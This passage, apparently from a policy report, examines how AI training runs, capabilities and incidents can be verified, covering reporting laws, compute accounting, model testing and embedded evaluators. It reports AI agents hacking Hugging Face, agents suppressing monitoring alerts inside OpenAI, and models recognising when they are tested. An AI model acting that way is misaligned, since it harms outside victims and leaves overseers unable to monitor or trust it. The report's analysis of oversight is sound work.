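Spreading the chips out also gives investigators more sites to find. If each of the 20 sites had a 10 per cent chance of discovery, independently of the others, the chance of finding at least one would be about 88 per cent. But finding one would not necessarily reveal the other 19. If all the sites shared a design that satellites could not recognise, the chances of discovery would not be independent, and the chance of finding any site would be much lower.

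An underground site has no visible building, so a verifier has to rely more on chip records, electricity, evidence of construction and people. Koopmanschap and Barten note that seismic sensors can pick up activity below ground only from close by, so the sensors can help confirm a suspicion but are unsuitable for searching a country.

A search on the ground would miss computers in orbit, but they would be hard to hide. Governments track satellites with radar and telescopes, and the size of a satellite's solar panels limits its power. Panels in orbit produce roughly 400 watts per square metre in full sunlight, so 15 megawatts would take about 37,000 square metres, or around five football pitches. However, a fleet of small satellites could split the computing, as distributed sites can on the ground. States declare most of their satellites to the United Nations, but the declarations give only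 the satellites' orbit and general purpose, not their computing capacity.

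## Training runs and capability claims: what cannot be seen from outside

The first laws on advanced AI mostly concern things that happen inside computers: how much computation went into a model, what the model can do and whether it has caused harm. Developers can answer these questions from their own records, but outsiders often have little evidence until a developer releases the model or something goes wrong.

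### What developers must report

Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once the training of a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP, or once the developer knows that it will. The Act presumes that a model trained with this much compute poses a systemic risk, so the developer must also test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine developers who break them.

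California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish a report with each new model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois will require audits from 2028. Companies can meet several of these duties with one document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, is meant to satisfy both the California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

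| What the developer reports | Where | Trace outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute above a threshold | EU | Indirect: the size of the data centre, if its location is known |
| Safety framework | California, New York | None that shows whether staff follow it |
| Tests of a new model | EU, California | Partial: outsiders can test the released version |
| Risks from models used only internally | California | None |
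| Serious incidents | EU, California, New York | Only if they affect someone outside |
| Audits | Illinois, from 2028 | None, since auditors work from internal records |

From October 2023 to January 2025, the US government had a reporting rule that satellites could have helped to check. President Biden's executive order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ FLOP a second. At peak 8-bit speed, such a cluster needs about 50,000 H100s and 73 megawatts of IT power, well above the minimum size that satellites can usually detect. President Trump revoked the order, and the laws that have followed set their thresholds by the computing used for a model, which is much harder to observe.

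Incidents sometimes become visible from outside because a victim reports them. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. If an agent disables a monitoring system inside its developer's network, there is no outside victim to report it.

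### Why a training run leaves so little trace

The hypothetical 100-megawatt site described earlier, with 69,000 H100s running at 35 per cent of their peak speed, would pass the EU threshold in under two and a half days and the California threshold in 24 days. Nothing outside the building would change when it passed either threshold. The computing total can also build up over several months and at several sites, and California's law includes computing used to adjust the model later.

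The purpose of the computing is just as hard to see, and some kinds of training resemble ordinary use even from the inside. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, and the training software strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Much of the computing goes into generating these attempts, and the chips do the same kind of work when customers use a model.

If a developer publishes enough detail, outsiders can at least check whether its figures fit together. A common approximation for the computing needed to train a language model is:

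training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) for each token (piece of text) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek also reported about 2.8 million chip-hours. The two figures agree if the chips ran at about 17 per cent of their peak 8-bit speed, which is low but plausible.

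This shows that the report is consistent, but it could still be false. Anyone can count the parameters because DeepSeek published the model, but the token count and chip-hours are self-reported. Training on 46 trillion tokens would have put the model over the EU threshold without changing its size.

Many developers publish none of these numbers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites compute and training information as examples of what the company withholds from the public because it is commercially sensitive. Anthropic says it will instead give outside evaluators deep access to its information.

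### Records from inside the data centre

Because images cannot show what chips are doing, researchers have proposed compute accounting. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, the owner keeps a register of what its chips did, a verifier checks that the register is correct, and the owner then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden training run.

The share of chip use that a verifier must account for depends on the compute threshold. Over 90 days, 69,000 H100s provide about 149 million chip-hours. At 35 per cent of peak speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 40 million of them, so the verifier could rule one out by accounting for more than 73 per cent of the chip-hours. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take only 4 million, so the verifier would have to account for more than 97 per cent. These shares would have to be higher if a cheat could run the chips more efficiently than the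 verifier assumed.

To check the register, a verifier could repeat randomly chosen pieces of the declared work and compare the results. If 5 per cent of the pieces were false, 60 repeats would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false piece. But the owner would have to hand over sensitive code and data, so both sides would need a data centre they trusted not to leak them. Nobody has built one for this purpose, and Baker and colleagues say that detecting code and data designed to fool such repeats is an unsolved problem.

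They also describe several ways to collect evidence from the chips:

- The chips could keep logs of their own activity. Some of the necessary security features are already common, but using them to check a hostile owner raises unsolved technical problems, and insecure chips might need replacing.
- Devices attached to the network could intercept the data that chips exchange and compare them with the declared work. Some versions could fit existing chips, but nobody has yet shown how to analyse the data reliably.
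- Power meters and other sensors could estimate the total amount of computing, which should match the register. The meters exist, but a reliable method for converting their readings into computing does not.

Scher and Thiergart also propose making large training runs impractical instead of trying to recognise them. Chips would be grouped, perhaps 128 at a time, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Groups that train a model together must keep exchanging updates to its parameters. If the model has a trillion parameters and each update takes two bytes, that is 2 terabytes per training step. A link limited to 100 megabytes a second would take about five and a half hours to carry that much data, but could still carry text to a very large number of customers. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, but warn that better methods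 for training across distant sites are making verification harder. The limit would also do little to stop groups from generating the attempts at tasks that models learn from in reinforcement learning.

Inspections and whistleblower programmes could start sooner than any of these. California's law already protects some employees of AI developers who report serious dangers, but no inspectors yet enter AI data centres under an international agreement. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, seven include on-site inspectors, four include chip-based checks and three include repeating declared work.

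Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly confident that inspectors could prevent violations at a site they control, because they could cut the power as a last resort. That would also stop the lawful work there, so the owner would lose a lot because the verifier was unsure. Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful that a verifier could tell permitted work from forbidden work while the chips keep running, especially if the owner is a state with large resources.

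### Testing a released model

Remote sensing has a closer equivalent for capabilities than for training runs. Once a company sells access to a model over the internet, outsiders can test it on tasks they choose and score the answers themselves. A success is good evidence of a capability. A model that repairs a fault in a program it has never seen can repair at least some faults. But a failure may mean only that the testers gave poor instructions, allowed too little time or ran into a safeguard that blocks certain requests.

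The results also depend on the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do during a test. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments that people can solve. On the same day, the model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other companies' models, while OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the test. Both scores are genuine, but if the foundation had run only its standard harness, outsiders would have greatly underestimated what the model could do with a more suitable one.

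A test also needs tasks hard enough to measure the model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. It says that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June 2026, it published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and cautioned that they were not robust.

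A developer can report a higher score than an outsider measures without having exaggerated. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests of DeepSeek's models. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults, the V3.1 model repaired about 55 per cent, while DeepSeek had reported 66. But CAISI also measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at about 67 per cent, compared with the 72.5 per cent that Anthropic had reported. Developers usually test their models under favourable conditions, so part of DeepSeek's 11-point gap probably has the same cause as Anthropic's gap of about 6. CAISI is independent of DeepSeek but belongs to the government of a rival country. Its results are easier to trust because sceptics can download DeepSeek's models for free and repeat the tests.

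When a model runs only on its developer's computers, testers cannot be sure that they are all using the same version, or that customers will get the version they tested. Scher and Thiergart suggest running both the test and the public service in a protected part of the chip that can confirm which model is loaded without revealing the model itself. Early versions of this technology exist, but they may not withstand an attack by a state.

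Testing is especially weak evidence that a model never does something. If 300 tests show no dangerous behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, because a model with that rate would pass all 300 about 5 per cent of the time. At that rate, the behaviour would occur about 10,000 times in a million uses. This calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in normal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test, as one of the main limits of such work. Similarly, Zou found that air was cleaner on days when pollution monitors were running, although a model's change in behaviour need not be deliberate.

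Public testing also starts too late to catch some of the risks that laws now cover. Apollo Research argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, and that a test of the finished model could not have caught it. It adds that some of the most serious risks may come from models that a company uses internally long before their release. Apollo carries out evaluations for AI companies, so it has an interest in the wider access it recommends, but the argument about timing doesn't require trusting Apollo, because outsiders cannot query a model that has no public interface.

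### Reasons to claim more, and reasons to claim less

AI developers want investors and customers to believe that their models are powerful. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics questions. The version released in April 2025 scored about 10 per cent when Epoch AI tested it. OpenAI had used a different version and probably far more computing per question, so its figure may have been accurate, but customers could not buy that level of performance. Also in April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in a popular ranking based on users' votes. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the public version later ranked about thirtieth. Outside testing revealed both differences only after the models were available.

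A developer has a reason to understate its training compute when a high figure brings legal duties. It could report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 1.1 × 10²⁵ and avoid the EU's rules for models with systemic risk. No case of this appears to have been publicly documented, but that is only weak evidence of honesty because hardly anyone outside a company could detect it. California's revenue threshold is harder to evade because auditors already check large companies' accounts.

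Developers can also understate danger while advertising capability. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state calls the company's safety promises deceptive. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that every major AI developer faces the same problem, and that it has published detailed reports and cooperated with the state.

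Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI itself. The complaint cites its October disclosure that AI agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. No outsider could have observed that. If developers conclude that candid reports mainly supply material for lawsuits, they may investigate less or write vaguer reports. Lower penalties for self-reported violations, as in Kaplow and Shavell's model, could reduce that risk.

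A regulator can also compare what a developer tells different audiences, as Epoch AI does with permit applications and press releases. For example, a developer might advertise that its model can do the work of an expert biologist but report that it gives little help with biological tasks.

### Evaluators inside the company

Since September 2026 several developers have promised to let outsiders examine what public testing cannot reach. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. It doesn't name the auditors or set technical standards for what they must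 test, and no government agency supervises it.

The government has also asked for some access. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that in June President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine advanced models before release. A federal task force created on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities by early February 2027.

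Embedded evaluators go further than traditional auditors. They work inside a company for weeks or months, and may examine unfinished models, training data and records of misbehaviour. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table draws on their own statements, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

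| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether safeguards would notice | Needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to publish what staff say |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Cannot publish results about models used only internally |
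| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Outside evaluators with internal access can see evidence that no public interface provides. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying models during training and internal use. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run and will see intermediate versions of the model and records from the monitoring systems, so it could find failures that OpenAI's tests had missed.

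Under the terms described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI still controls much of what the evaluators can collect. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions of confidential information. Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. It keeps editorial control of its report, will list the requests that OpenAI refused and will send an unredacted version to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

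Critics think these limits break Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's pledge an overpromise that the company now wanted to abandon. OpenAI says that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

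The restriction on conversations is serious because employees are often the best source of evidence about problems that nobody recorded. Suppose an engineer tells an evaluator that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. The evaluator can publish this if the logs confirm it or OpenAI vouches for it. If the logs are missing and OpenAI declines, the evaluator can say only that the company refused to confirm something and explain how that limits the evaluator's conclusions. Readers then at least know that the report has a gap.

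Money can also compromise independence. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, and METR said in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it doesn't depend on fees from one developer. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic directly pays its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Anthropic says that evaluators should not be financially or operationally dependent on the company they examine, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that they should have no other significant business with it either. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but the joint business gives it a reason to avoid embarrassing Anthropic.

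An experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much an auditor's independence could matter. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories that normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limits, and the factories cut their emissions. The effect may be different for auditors of AI companies, who have reputations to protect and are examining something harder to measure than factory emissions. But under both the accord and the current agreements, developers choose their own evaluators, and no public authority pays the evaluators or rechecks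 their work.

Embedded evaluation also gives the public less to check. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. The review says that the risk report relies substantially on non-public evidence, including an internal survey of how staff used the company's models. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions and tried to mark where its own conclusions relied on such evidence. Readers can judge METR's reasoning but cannot repeat its analysis, whereas sceptics could use commercial images to repeat the analysis of China's missile silos. A second evaluator could repeat METR's analysis if the developer granted it the same access.
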